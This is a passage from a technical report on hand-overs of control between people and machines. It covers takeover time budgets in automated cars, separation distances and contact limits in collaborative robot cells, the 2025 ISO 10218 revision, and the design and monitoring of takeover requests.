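The car must therefore recognise the problem more than 361 metres away. Each second it spends confirming that an object is real and in its lane adds another 36 metres. A bend, the brow of a hill or a lorry in front can limit the view to much less than that, however good the sensors are. In the Philadelphia crash, the car's sensors registered the stationary vehicle at about 15 metres.

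Maps can provide far more notice of anything that stays in one place, such as an exit or the end of the approved stretch of motorway. Eriksson points out that ordinary navigation services already warn drivers about roadworks, so he sees no reason to give drivers only a short time to take over there. A map can't warn of a crash that happened a minute ago. Zhang and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors, or cars that pass warnings to one another.

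The car can also gain time by slowing down. If it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared, it covers 361 − ½ × 2 × 10² = 261 metres in the same 10 seconds, and its speed falls to 58 km/h. It travels 100 metres less, but braking creates some risk from faster traffic behind, as well as the hazard Monkhouse found in handing over a car that is already braking.

Takeover times don't include the time needed for the manoeuvre itself. Suppose a driver reading a magazine at 130 km/h gets 10 seconds' warning of a blocked lane. If she takes over after 6.1 seconds, she has about 140 metres in which to brake or change lanes. If she takes over after 9.8 seconds, she has about 7 metres and will hit the obstacle. An experimenter would record both as takeovers within the time budget. A budget that covers 95% of takeover times therefore gives fewer than 95% of drivers enough time to avoid the obstacle.

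### Adding a buffer and adapting it to the driver

Liang, Calvert and van Lint call the time left over the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

In the experiment, the 57 drivers travelled at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway until the car detected a crash ahead and asked them to take over, always giving them 7 seconds. They had to change lanes, pass the crash and move back. Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three versions of a memory task in which they tracked the position of a blue box. Afterwards, they said how much more or less time they would have liked.

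Nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds. Drivers with a longer buffer braked less sharply, felt safer and were more satisfied. These effects levelled off at a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. Neither the traffic nor the memory task significantly affected how long drivers spent on the evasive manoeuvre, but signs of rushed control appeared when the manoeuvre took less than 1 second.

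The preferred buffer was also fairly stable. People who took over quickly wanted a median of 6.35 seconds on top of their takeover time, and slower people wanted 5.30. Liang and colleagues turned this into a rule for an adaptive time budget:

- If the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, time budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 seconds.
- If it is longer than 3 seconds, time budget = predicted takeover time + 5.30 seconds.

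The rule gives a driver 8.35 seconds when the car predicts a need for 2 seconds, and 11.30 seconds when it predicts 6. Its average error, compared with the times drivers had asked for, was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds. On a second measure, which gives large errors more weight, the error was 16% smaller.

This is a sensible framework, but the evidence for the numbers is thin because the experimenters never varied the buffer. The budget was always 7 seconds, so a driver with a 6-second buffer was one who took over in 1 second. The good results at 5 to 6 seconds may therefore mean that quick drivers drive well, and they don't show that a slow driver would do equally well with the same buffer.

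The comparison with 7 seconds also favors the adaptive budget, because the rule came from the preferences of these same drivers, who had already said that 7 seconds was too short. A fixed budget of 9 seconds might also have done better than 7. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that no driver has yet experienced the adaptive budget.

Because of the step at 3 seconds, a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.1 seconds gets a budget of 8.40 seconds, almost a second less than the 9.35 seconds given to a driver with a predicted time of 3.0, even though the first driver is slower. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the same preferences, which avoids this problem: preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14. It gives the slower driver 8.8 seconds and the faster one 8.7.

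### Fixed or adaptive

A fixed time budget is easy to specify, test and explain to drivers, but it has to suit every driver and situation. Liang and colleagues' review cites Tanshi and Söffker, who found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Most people will find a fixed budget long if it gives enough time to a driver who reacts slowly and is reading a magazine in heavy traffic.

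The harm from this is less certain than the review suggests. Huang and Pitts warn that drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it, particularly if they can't see a problem yet. J. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers gave more attention to their side task when the first and second warnings were 9 seconds apart than when they were 7 seconds apart. But the older drivers in an experiment by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15. Early notice may look like a mistake when it concerns an obstacle beyond the next bend rather than a motorway exit, where the reason is clear.

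For obstacles, earlier requests also tend to mean more requests, because conditions further ahead are less certain and some problems clear up before the car arrives. Each needless request causes an unnecessary takeover and makes the next request easier to ignore. If steering takes 35 to 40 seconds to settle and the car hands over every five minutes, the driver spends about an eighth of the journey steering unsteadily. Frequent takeovers would also give the driver practice, which made people about a second faster in Zhang and colleagues' analysis.

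An adaptive budget avoids some of these problems only if the prediction is right. Suppose the predicted time is 2 seconds and the car allows the driver 8.35. If she takes 8, she has about a third of a second left. A system that misread drivers, as the BlueCruise camera did in San Antonio, would set the shortest budgets for those who need the longest to take over.

Adapting the time budget also requires time to spare. Liang limits her proposal to planned takeovers with little urgency, such as those for the end of an automated stretch, roadworks or bad weather. If the car in front brakes suddenly, the system can't give the driver more time, and Liang leaves such cases to automated fallback.

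It is probably safest to let a prediction lengthen the time budget but never shorten it. Under Liang and colleagues' rule, any driver with a predicted takeover time below 4.7 seconds would get less than the 10 seconds Mercedes-Benz already gives. A designer could instead set a fixed minimum from the slow tail of takeover times plus a tested buffer, and add time when the driver is holding something or traffic is heavy. If the car can't detect a hazard early enough to give the driver that minimum at 130 km/h, it should drive more slowly.

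## Setting distance, speed and force margins in a robot cell

In automated driving, the time budget for a hand-over has to cover the driver's reaction time. A robot cell usually protects workers without relying on their reactions, since they may have their backs to the arm. The robot slows down, stops or keeps any contact too gentle to hurt them. The designer therefore sets a distance, a speed or a force, and seldom includes human reaction time in the calculation.

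The figures for these margins are easier to get than in driving, because a robot with the same load, speed and posture takes about the same time to stop on every test, whereas the slowest drivers take several times as long to respond as the typical driver. Detecting the person reliably is the hard part. *Emergent risks to workplace safety* (Jansen, van der Beek and colleagues, 2018), a report for the Dutch employment ministry, calls the sensors and software that replace the fence a "soft cage".

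### The protective separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring depends on the protective separation distance, the shortest distance allowed between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person. Nelson Shea, in *Collaborative Robot Technical Specification ISO/TS 15066 Update*, gives the formula from ISO's 2016 specification:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards him at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react (T_r), and the robot then brakes evenly to a halt in 0.3 seconds (T_s).

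| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot travels while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.20 m |
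| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot | Assumed | 0.10 m |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.19 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's own movement. A cell that doesn't measure how fast people are moving uses a default speed of 1.6 m/s for them, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors.

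A slower sensor or a heavier load increases the distance considerably:

| Change to the example | S_p |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 m |
| Slower sensor, so the reaction takes 0.3 s | 1.71 m |
| Heavier load, so stopping takes 0.6 s | 1.82 m |
| Both | 2.34 m |
| Robot moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes equally hard | 0.79 m |
| Robot moves at 0.25 m/s and brakes equally hard | 0.61 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the separation distance, because the person and the robot both keep moving at full speed during that time. With the slower sensor, the circle around the tool with this distance as its radius has roughly twice the area, so more passers-by will enter it and stop the robot.

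The factor of ½ for braking is also an assumption, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses to represent a robot that slows down steadily. If a robot keeps most of its speed until late in the stop, the braking distance in the example approaches 0.30 m instead of 0.15 m. A designer should use measured stopping distances for the actual load and repeat the calculation whenever someone fits a heavier gripper.

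Published examples need the same care. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s, which is close to the figure in the table. But its system measures from the robot's base, and an outstretched arm is nearer to the operator than the base. A designer who measures from the base has to add the reach of the arm and the size of its load, such as a flywheel cover a metre across.

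*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives a separation distance of only 0.236 m for a larger arm moving at 5 m/s, before allowing for intrusion and the person's position. That looks far too short. It assumes a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 cm, but a robot that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in that time travels 25 cm. The 4-millisecond reaction time covers two cycles of the robot's controller and leaves no time for a sensor to detect anyone.

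### Slowing down instead of stopping

The designer can also turn the calculation round and ask how fast the robot may move at the current distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. With even braking, the answer is

v_max = √(v_h² + (a × T_r)² + 2a × (S − U)) − a × T_r − v_h

where v_h is the person's speed, a is how hard the robot brakes, S is the current distance, and U is the allowance for intrusion and uncertainty. The robot in the example brakes at 3.33 m/s², so it may move at 0.78 m/s when the person is 1.0 m away, 0.52 m/s at 0.8 m and 0.23 m/s at 0.6 m. At 0.46 m, it must already be standing still.

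Many cells use a simpler version with three areas, which *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes as green, yellow and red. The robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green area, slows down when they enter the yellow area and stops when they enter the red. If the robot in the example slows to 0.25 m/s, the yellow area has to begin at least 1.19 m from the arm and the red area at least 0.61 m.

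Universal Robots, a cobot manufacturer, provides two sets of limits for this purpose, normal and reduced. When the scanner detects that the person has left, the robot may return to the normal limits without anyone pressing a button. An assessor should list that as a transfer because the duty to keep clear shifts back towards the worker.

### Entering and leaving hand-guiding

No separation distance can protect a worker who is holding the arm. The margins in hand-guiding are a speed limit and a set of conditions for starting and ending it. Omron's *Collaborative Robot Hand Guiding Application*, a white paper from shortly before the 2016 specification, and Nelson Shea's account of that specification give much the same sequence:

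| Moment | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Operator enters | The robot is in a monitored stop |
| Operator enters too early | The robot makes a protective stop, and he has to reset it before he can guide it |
| Guiding begins | He has deliberately switched on the guiding function and is holding an enabling switch |
| Guiding continues | The arm stays below a monitored speed and, if his safety depends on it, within set limits of space |
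| Automatic motion resumes | Everyone has left the safeguarded space |

Omron treats a restart button as optional for the last step. In the flywheel-cover cell, even two confirmations left a safety gap, so it is better to require both a sensor that covers the whole floor and a deliberate restart from outside the cell.

The 250 mm/s ceiling applies to a function called reduced speed, though people often assume it is the limit for hand-guiding. *Safety design process for collaborative robots* (Malm, 2022) distinguishes reduced speed from monitored speed, which the designer may set higher. According to Universal Robots, the 2011 edition of the robot standard required hand-guiding equipment to have a monitored speed that the designer could adjust, while Omron asked for both functions. The designer therefore has to justify a limit for the particular task.

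Human reaction time does matter here, because Omron expects the operator to avoid being crushed between the arm and a wall or column. Suppose he needs half a second to notice that the arm is pushing him towards a bench and let go of the switch. Adding the system's reaction time and braking from the example, the arm moves another 16 cm at 0.25 m/s, but 75 cm at 1.0 m/s. In a tight space, only the lower speed would give him much chance of stopping the arm in time.

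A buyer should also check what a manufacturer means by hand-guiding. Universal Robots lets people move its e-Series arms by hand to program them in manual mode, but doesn't offer hand-guiding during automatic operation. A cell where an operator guides a part into place in every cycle needs hand-guiding that works in automatic operation.

### When robot and person touch

Power and force limiting allows contact, so its margin is the force or pressure that a part of the body can tolerate. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* distinguishes transient contact, where the robot pushes a person who is free to move away, from quasi-static contact, where it clamps part of the body, such as a hand against a table. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces.

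The 2016 specification set the limits at the onset of pain, well below the level of injury. The limits came from a University of Mainz study that tested 29 points on the body. Designers had to prevent any contact with the head, throat and neck, and Nelson Shea warns that telling workers not to bend over isn't enough.

For transient contact, *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* turns the force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring. The energy of the collision must not exceed what the spring can absorb before it reaches the maximum force, which gives

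v_max = (F_max ÷ √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

Here F_max is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. With illustrative values of F_max = 200 N, k = 25,000 N/m, m_r = 10 kg and m_h = 40 kg, the robot may move at up to 0.45 m/s. If a heavier load raises m_r to 20 kg, the limit falls to 0.35 m/s.

The formula doesn't cover clamping. A trapped hand can't move away, and the motors can keep pressing after the arm has used up its kinetic energy. The designer has to remove places where the arm could trap someone, or also limit the motors' force.

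The designer can combine separation monitoring with contact limits. In the separation example, the robot's permitted speed falls to 0.45 m/s when the person is about 0.75 m away. With separation monitoring alone, the robot would have to stop at 0.46 m. If it also meets the contact limits, it can keep moving at 0.45 m/s as the person comes closer. This avoids many stops, but it is suitable only where any contact would be a push against a part of the body that can withstand it.

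### What changed in 2025

The rules for industrial robots are in ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), which has one part for the robot and another for the application and the cell. The two parts replace editions from 2011 and incorporate most of ISO/TS 15066, a specification from 2016.

| Subject | 2011 editions and 2016 specification | 2025 editions |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative methods | Four, with most of the detail in the specification | Three, with the requirements in the standard itself |
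| Separation distance | Formula in the specification | Binding annex |
| Contact limits | Figures in the specification | Advisory annex, with another on validation |
| Manual high speed with some protection off | Allowed, for watching the process | No longer allowed |
| Reliability of safety functions | One level for nearly all of them | A level for each function, or one that a detailed risk assessment supports |
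| Small, weak robots | Same rules as for large ones | Separate class with lighter requirements |

A designer working today should take the separation calculation from the binding annex, even if an older guide gives the same formula.

*Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work, gives the clearest account of the mode changes, based on the final drafts. The drafts treat activating a mode as a safety function, but not selecting one. Picking the wrong mode on a tablet should therefore not create a hazard by itself, and the designer can concentrate on making activation reliable. Only one control station, local or remote, may be active at a time, which helps prevent two people from commanding the robot at once.

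A change from separation monitoring to hand-guiding may not count as a change of operating mode, since the robot can stay in automatic mode throughout. An assessor who checks only the mode selector would miss this change, so the clause on transitions for collaborative applications matters here.

KAN gives the limits of the new class for small robots as a moving mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 N and a speed of 250 mm/s. The Robot Report, a trade publication, notes that these robots may do certain collaborative tasks without any safety features. But the class describes the bare robot, so the designer still has to assess the tool and the workpiece.

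IBF Solutions reports that the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards in September 2026. A manufacturer who follows them can presume that the machine meets the legal safety requirements they cover. ISO's European edition requires countries to withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027. ISO's *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems* (2026), meant to explain how to use the part that covers cells, is still a draft.

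The ISO standard also excludes some hazards that matter for hand-overs, including those from the movement of a mobile platform carrying a robot. The designer of a mobile cobot that follows its operator therefore needs other rules for the base.

### What people do near the robot

The separation formula is based on a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. A worker who hurries at 2.5 m/s covers 1.0 m in the 0.4 seconds the robot needs to stop. That is 36 cm more than the formula allows for, and more than the whole allowance for intrusion and uncertainty. But people near a robot are usually standing still or moving slowly, and then the margin is much larger than they need.

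A cell that measures the person's speed could use that speed to calculate the separation distance, instead of an assumed one. At 0.3 m/s, the distance in the example would be only 0.67 m. But a person can go from standing to lunging for a dropped part within the time the robot takes to stop. The shorter distance is safe only if the designer can show that this won't happen, or that any contact would be harmless.

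Designers have little evidence to guide them in setting these margins. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Huck and colleagues that names the difficulty of predicting human behaviour as one reason experts struggle to assess these cells. The paper's own measurements come from recorded scenarios, including two in which an arm brings an object to a person. The arm moved in almost the same way in both, but in the one labelled dangerous, the person stood much closer during the first few seconds and stayed close for longer. The robot's program can therefore be identical in a safe cycle and a dangerous one, though two recordings are too few to establish how often workers stand too close.

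### Do fixed margins invite people to bypass them?

Nelson Shea argues that uniform rules can be too restrictive, or can require people to defeat safeguards to do certain tasks. She gives no figures, but the argument is plausible. Production is delayed when a robot stops whenever someone walks past, and the person affected may be able to move the scanner or switch it off. At Ajin, people skipped the lockout in front of their supervisors, although lockout is a procedure, not a distance margin.

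The 2025 rules add a normal stop function, which IBF Solutions says should reduce misuse of the emergency stop, for example at the end of a shift. But the ban on manual high speed with some protection off could encourage misuse, because some technicians will still have to watch fast welds from close up. The designer needs to provide a window or a camera for them.

Risk assessment is supposed to fit the margins to the task, but it usually describes average conditions. *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation* (2022), from the Australian state regulator SafeWork NSW, multiplies scores from 1 to 3 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. In its example, a collision with a cobot scores 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. A laser scanner and better training reduce the likelihood to 1 and the total to 6, but the detection score stays at 3 even though the scanner's job is to detect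 people. The total is also the same whether the worker is watching the arm or has turned away to talk to someone.

Dynamic risk assessment tries to solve this by recalculating the hazard while the robot works. Katranis and colleagues combine three scores between 0 and 1. One rises as the person gets closer, one as the robot moves faster or more directly towards him, and one as he turns his head away from the tool. The head score counts double:

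total hazard = (distance score + speed score + 2 × head score) ÷ 4

Suppose the person is at the minimum distance, with a distance score of 1, and the speed score is 0.55, about the highest in the recordings. The total is 0.39 if he is facing the tool and rises to 0.89 if he turns his head by 90 degrees. A robot could slow down only when he looks away, which would lose less production time than slowing down whenever he is near.

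There are good reasons not to rely on this score yet. Head direction is weak evidence of attention, as the Philadelphia crash showed for drivers' gaze. A worker fitting a part should often be looking at the part rather than the tool. The head score counts double because it is the only one about the person, and that weight is not based on accident data. The total is also zero whenever the robot moves at less than 250 mm/s, although a slow arm can still clamp a hand.

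The method also doesn't tell a designer which safeguard to use. In *Orienting safety assurance with outcomes of hazard analysis and risk assessment*, Chemweno, Pintelon and Decre found that research on cobots more generally often didn't make clear how designers got from their hazard analysis to their safeguards.

For now, a live hazard score is best used to add caution. The robot can slow down early when someone looks away, but the separation distance and contact limits still apply however attentive the person seems. Designers could also use recorded scores to find where in the cycle people regularly come too close, then move a parts bin or change the arm's path instead of making the robot stop more often.

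## Designing the request, the confirmation and the check on readiness

Time and distance margins help only if both parties agree on when control passes. Pilots in aircraft with two sets of controls need the same agreement. The aviation magazine Flying reports that accidents have followed misunderstandings about who had control, because both pilots may try to fly the aircraft or neither may. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore recommends a three-step spoken exchange. The instructor tells the student "You have the flight controls", the student answers "I have the flight controls", and the instructor repeats "You have the flight controls".

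When the student answers, the instructor knows that she has accepted control, and when he repeats the words, she knows that he heard her. The instructor keeps flying until she answers, because if he let go as he spoke and she hadn't heard him, nobody would be flying the aircraft.

A hand-over between a person and a machine needs the same discipline, plus a check that the receiver is ready:

| Step | If it is missing in a car | If it is missing in a robot cell |
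|---|---|---|
| Announce the transfer | The system switches off silently and the driver keeps reading | The arm moves off while someone is leaning over the workpiece |
| Check that the receiver is ready | A sleeping driver gets the steering | The robot restarts with a colleague behind it |
| Transfer a stated part of the task | The driver takes over the speed and thinks the car is still steering | The operator pushes an arm that is still following its program |
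| Confirm | The driver lets go although the system has refused to activate | The operator turns his back on a robot that has only paused |
| Keep the giver in charge until then | The car stops steering when the alarm sounds | The light curtain goes off before anyone has agreed to watch for people |

The last rule needs adapting for robots. Either the driver or the system must be steering a moving car at every moment, so a short overlap is safer than a gap. A robot arm can usually stand still safely, so a gap in control of its motion does no harm, while an overlap could injure the operator. However, monitoring for people in the robot cell must continue without a gap. The sensor should stay active until a person has accepted the job of monitoring, and that person should continue until the sensor is working again.

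### Sound, light and vibration

A driver who is reading can easily miss a light on the dashboard. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an experiment in which Politis and colleagues tested every combination of sound, light and vibration. Drivers took over faster when an urgent request used several of these at once, and took over less well when it used light alone. These results agree with Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis.

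No single type of signal reaches everyone. A driver feels a vibrating seat only if she is sitting properly in it. Some drivers can't hear an alarm, so *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) tested light, vibration and the two together. Workers in noisy plants often wear ear protection, so designers of robot cells have a similar reason not to rely on a buzzer.

For Level 3 lane-keeping systems, the United Nations requires a visual request to take over, accompanied by sound, vibration or both from the start. Within 4 seconds, the request must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include vibration. The display must show hands and a steering wheel, and any film or game on the car's own screens must stop when the request begins. The car can't stop a film on the driver's phone, and a phone also keeps one of the driver's hands busy.

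Timing should start when the driver can perceive the signal, which may be later than when the software sends it. The delay is usually negligible for sound and light. It matters more for the system in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), which pairs a smell with a sound, because a scent takes time to reach the driver. If the software sends the two signals 3 seconds apart, the driver may perceive quite a different interval.

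### One alarm or several stages

When a car suddenly detects an obstacle, a single unmistakable alarm is probably best, since there is no time for anything else. A motorway exit, however, is predictable minutes ahead. *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* notes that researchers have recommended up to 60 seconds' notice for scheduled takeovers like this, but that long notice can make drivers misjudge the urgency. A staged request is meant to give early notice and still make clear when the driver has to act.

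*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) compared a single takeover request with a three-stage one (information, a warning and a command) in a driving simulator with 32 people. The car made the request as it approached a motorway exit, using speech, moving images or both. With the staged request, drivers sooner looked at the road and took over, spent less time preparing and were better prepared mentally. They also trusted the car more and reported a lower mental workload.

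Drivers who waited for the command before responding were among those who benefited most, which is encouraging because they are the ones a designer should worry about. But three messages can convey more than one, so the benefit may come partly from the extra information. The experiment covered only planned exits, so it does not support putting an information stage before an emergency alarm.

A request can also escalate within one stage. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes an experiment on drivers who had been allowed to sleep. The car raised the reclined seat and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every 5 seconds and became continuous for the last 5 seconds. Raising the seat was as necessary as the alarm because a driver reclined at 45 degrees is not properly positioned to steer, even when fully awake.

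Staged requests suit robot cells because most transfers there are planned. On the moving line described earlier, a lamp blinks before the operator's turn ends, which gives him time to finish a screw and step out. A sudden signal would make him more likely to rush.

### Explaining the reason and showing where to look

A driver who hears "vehicle breakdown ahead" can start looking for a broken-down vehicle, but the explanation takes time. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes requests for drone supervisors that begin with a beep, followed by a spoken reason and highlighted icons. The request took 10 seconds, and the supervisor then had up to 7 seconds to react. The designers separated the two periods so that nobody had to listen and decide at the same time. A car at 130 km/h would cover about 614 metres in those 17 seconds.

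*Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* uses a faster design that projects information onto the driver's view of the road. One version shows everything at once, while the other shows the request first, adds the reason after 1.5 seconds and gives advice such as "Please change lanes to the right" after 3 seconds. The staged version follows the order in which people make sense of a situation, but the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis was 2.72 seconds. Many drivers would therefore have started to act before the advice appeared, and some might then change their minds mid-manoeuvre. For urgent requests, it seems better to give the most useful words first and leave out the rest.

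The car can also direct the driver's eyes. The AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) describes a simulator study in which 12 people took over with and without such help. When another vehicle was about to enter the driver's blind spot, a red box appeared around the side mirror for 4 seconds, either steady or flashing five times a second. Drivers with the flashing box were less likely to hit a second hazard during the takeover.

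This addresses a common failure, in which a driver swerves around an obstacle and hits the car beside her. Twelve drivers, with an average age of 26, are too few to show how large the benefit is. The benefit also depends on the car's sensors. If they miss a motorcycle, the mirror stays dark, and a driver who has come to rely on the box may assume the lane is clear. Designers should test that case as well as the ones where the box works.

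### Confirming a takeover

The driver's confirmation has to be easy to give but hard to give by accident. These aims conflict in an emergency, when an elaborate procedure would delay the hand-over.

The United Nations deals with this by setting different rules for before and after a request. If the car hasn't asked the driver to take over, she can switch the system off using a control guarded against accidental use, such as one that needs a long press, a double press or two inputs at once. The car also has to make sure she is in control of the steering. Once the car has made a request, she can switch the system off by taking hold of the wheel, provided the car detects that she is attentive. She counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road or the mirrors, or if her head is turned mainly towards the driving task.

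Requiring hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is better than accepting a single touch, because a driver who grabs the wheel to pull herself upright doesn't complete the transfer if she is still looking at her phone. But a driver can meet both conditions without having seen the lorry in the next lane, so the car should still monitor her for signs that she is struggling after it hands over.

In a hand-guided robot cell, the operator confirms continuously by holding the enabling switches. This method can't be used in a car because stopping whenever the driver relaxed her grip would endanger the traffic behind.

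### Confirming an activation

When a driver hands the task to the car, the car is the receiver, and its readiness must be established first. Before a lane-keeping system may activate, the United Nations requires a self-check, a working recorder, a suitable road and conditions, and no relevant fault. The driver must be in her seat with her belt on and available to take over again. The system may start only after she deliberately requests it, and it must then show a signal near her line of sight.

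The protocol requires the driver to keep driving until she sees that signal. Kyle Shanahan apparently skipped this step when he bent down for his phone. A driver who has already looked away won't see the message that the car has rejected her request to activate the system. Using different sounds for rejection and success would be a simple improvement. The car could also sound an alarm if she lets go of the wheel soon after a rejected request.

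Before a robot restarts, the check has to establish where people are. Pressing a restart button outside the robot's reach shows only that the person pressing it is outside. The button should therefore be placed where that person can see the whole cell, and nobody should be able to press it from inside, even by stretching or using an object such as a broom handle.

Where several people work in a cell, each needs a way to keep the robot from starting. The padlocks at Ajin were meant to do this. A designer could instead have each worker take a key from a panel on entry, and make the robot unable to start until every key is back. This still fails if two people enter but take only one key, so a sensor covering the whole floor should back it up.

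The robot should also sound a horn and flash a lamp a few seconds before it restarts, so that anyone still inside has a chance to shout or hit a stop button. A slow first movement gives them a little longer. These are last defences and can't replace the check, since a person crouching behind a machine may not be able to reach anything in time. After the delay, a separate signal should tell the operator that the robot is in automatic mode, even while it stands still waiting for a part.

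### What monitoring can and can't measure

A car can check a driver's readiness with cameras and with sensors in the seat and steering wheel. Each measures something useful but leaves out something that matters:

| Signal | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze and head direction | Whether she is facing the road | Whether she has noticed the hazard |
| Hands | Whether they are free or on the wheel | Whether she is about to steer the right way |
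| Posture | Whether she can reach the wheel and pedals | Whether she knows the car's speed and mode |
| Blinking and eyelids | Signs of drowsiness | Whether an alert driver is daydreaming |
| Heart rate and sweating | Signs of stress or effort | What is causing it |

Combining signals helps in judging whether a driver is ready to take over. *Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) used three cameras to record the head, hands and body of drivers in a simulator, and classified their readiness with up to 95.8% accuracy. This system could presumably distinguish a driver who is facing the road with a phone in her hand from one whose hands are free, which a camera that tracks only her eyes can't do.

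None of these signals measures understanding, and the Philadelphia crash showed that even the "eyes on the road" signal can be wrong. *When Context Dominates* (2026) questions the assumption that a driver with nothing else to do is calm and ready. Questionnaires and measurements of sweating and brain activity all suggested that passive watching takes effort. Drivers responded faster and more consistently to a stationary crash than to some other hazards, so the same level of readiness may be enough for one takeover but not another.

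If there is time, the car can test the driver's understanding more directly. Pfeifer, Pomiersky and Remlinger (2022) propose a software function that builds up the driver's situation awareness and verifies it at the end of a longer transfer from Level 4. A designer might, for instance, have the car ask the driver to identify the vehicle beside her before handing over the steering. This would be practical before a planned exit, but not when an obstacle is 5 seconds away.

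The law requires much less than continuous knowledge of the driver's state. United Nations rules require the car to detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and a conscious head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If they are missing, the car must warn the driver, and after 15 more seconds it must ask her to take over. A driver who fell asleep just after giving both signs could go up to 45 seconds without a takeover request, or about 1.6 km at 130 km/h. Manufacturers may design the car to respond sooner, and a good drowsiness detector should make it do so.

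### DeepTake: predicting the takeover

A car could adapt more usefully if it knew in advance how a particular driver would respond. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2020), in *DeepTake*, trained a neural network to predict this from the 10 seconds before a request. Its inputs were:

- eye movements, from special glasses
- heart rate and sweating, from a wearable sensor
- the driver's other activity: talking, using a phone, reading or solving arithmetic problems
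- speed, lane position, distance to the hazard, and the position of the wheel and pedals
- the driver's gender and answers to questionnaires about workload and stress

The network makes three separate predictions. The table's last column gives the best result among six other machine-learning methods the researchers tried.

| Prediction | Possible answers | DeepTake's accuracy | Best alternative |
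|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Takes over or doesn't | 96% | 92% |
| Time | Under 2.6 s, 2.6 to 6.1 s, or over 6.1 s | 93% | 73% |
| Quality | High, medium or low, by how far the car moves sideways | 83% | 82% |

The data came from a simple simulator with a 30-inch monitor. The researchers recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 and analysed data from 17. Each participant went through 45 events and took over by pressing two buttons on the wheel at the same time. The roughly 2 million observations reported in the paper are sensor readings from only 765 events, and readings from one driver a fraction of a second apart add little new information.

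The labels should also be interpreted with care. In 18 of each driver's 45 events, the alarm was false, so a driver who did nothing may have been right. The score for takeover quality was highest when the car moved over by about one lane and low if it stayed in its lane, so a driver who braked and stopped safely behind the obstacle would score badly.

Even if the 96% accuracy figure were completely reliable, it would not show that the system is safe. Suppose that 20 drivers in every 1,000 won't respond to a request. A program that always predicts a response would be right 98% of the time but miss all 20. A program that was 96% accurate both for drivers who respond and for those who don't would find about 19 of the 20, but it would also raise about 39 false warnings, so most of its warnings would be wrong. It would still miss one driver, who would get a request she was not going to answer.

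An overall percentage gives all errors equal weight, although wrongly predicting a fast takeover is more dangerous than wrongly predicting a slow one. DeepTake also puts every takeover longer than 6.1 seconds into one class, so it doesn't distinguish a driver who needs 7 seconds from one who needs 20. The researchers want a later version to predict the time in seconds, because a designer would need that figure to set a time budget.

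Pakdamanian and colleagues suggest that the car could warn drivers to do less of their other task if it predicts a slow or poor takeover. This is sensible because a mistake would do little harm. They also have in mind letting people carry on reading if the program rates them as ready, which would be much riskier. They acknowledge that the system needs testing on real roads and without the questionnaires.

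### Checking a robot operator, and the privacy objection

An equivalent check in a robot cell would depend on the type of transfer. Before hand-guiding, it would confirm that the arm has stopped and that the operator has both hands on the controls and isn't between the arm and a wall. Before a restart, it would count people in and out and look for anyone still inside the cell, including someone kneeling or hidden by the workpiece. The operator's alertness matters less than his location, because a robot can safely restart when a sleepy operator is outside the fence.

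Understanding matters more when a worker clears a fault. He may not know which step the robot will resume at, so the control panel could show the robot's next movement and have him choose the correct starting position. This takes a few seconds and, unlike a camera pointed at his face, tests what he knows about the robot.

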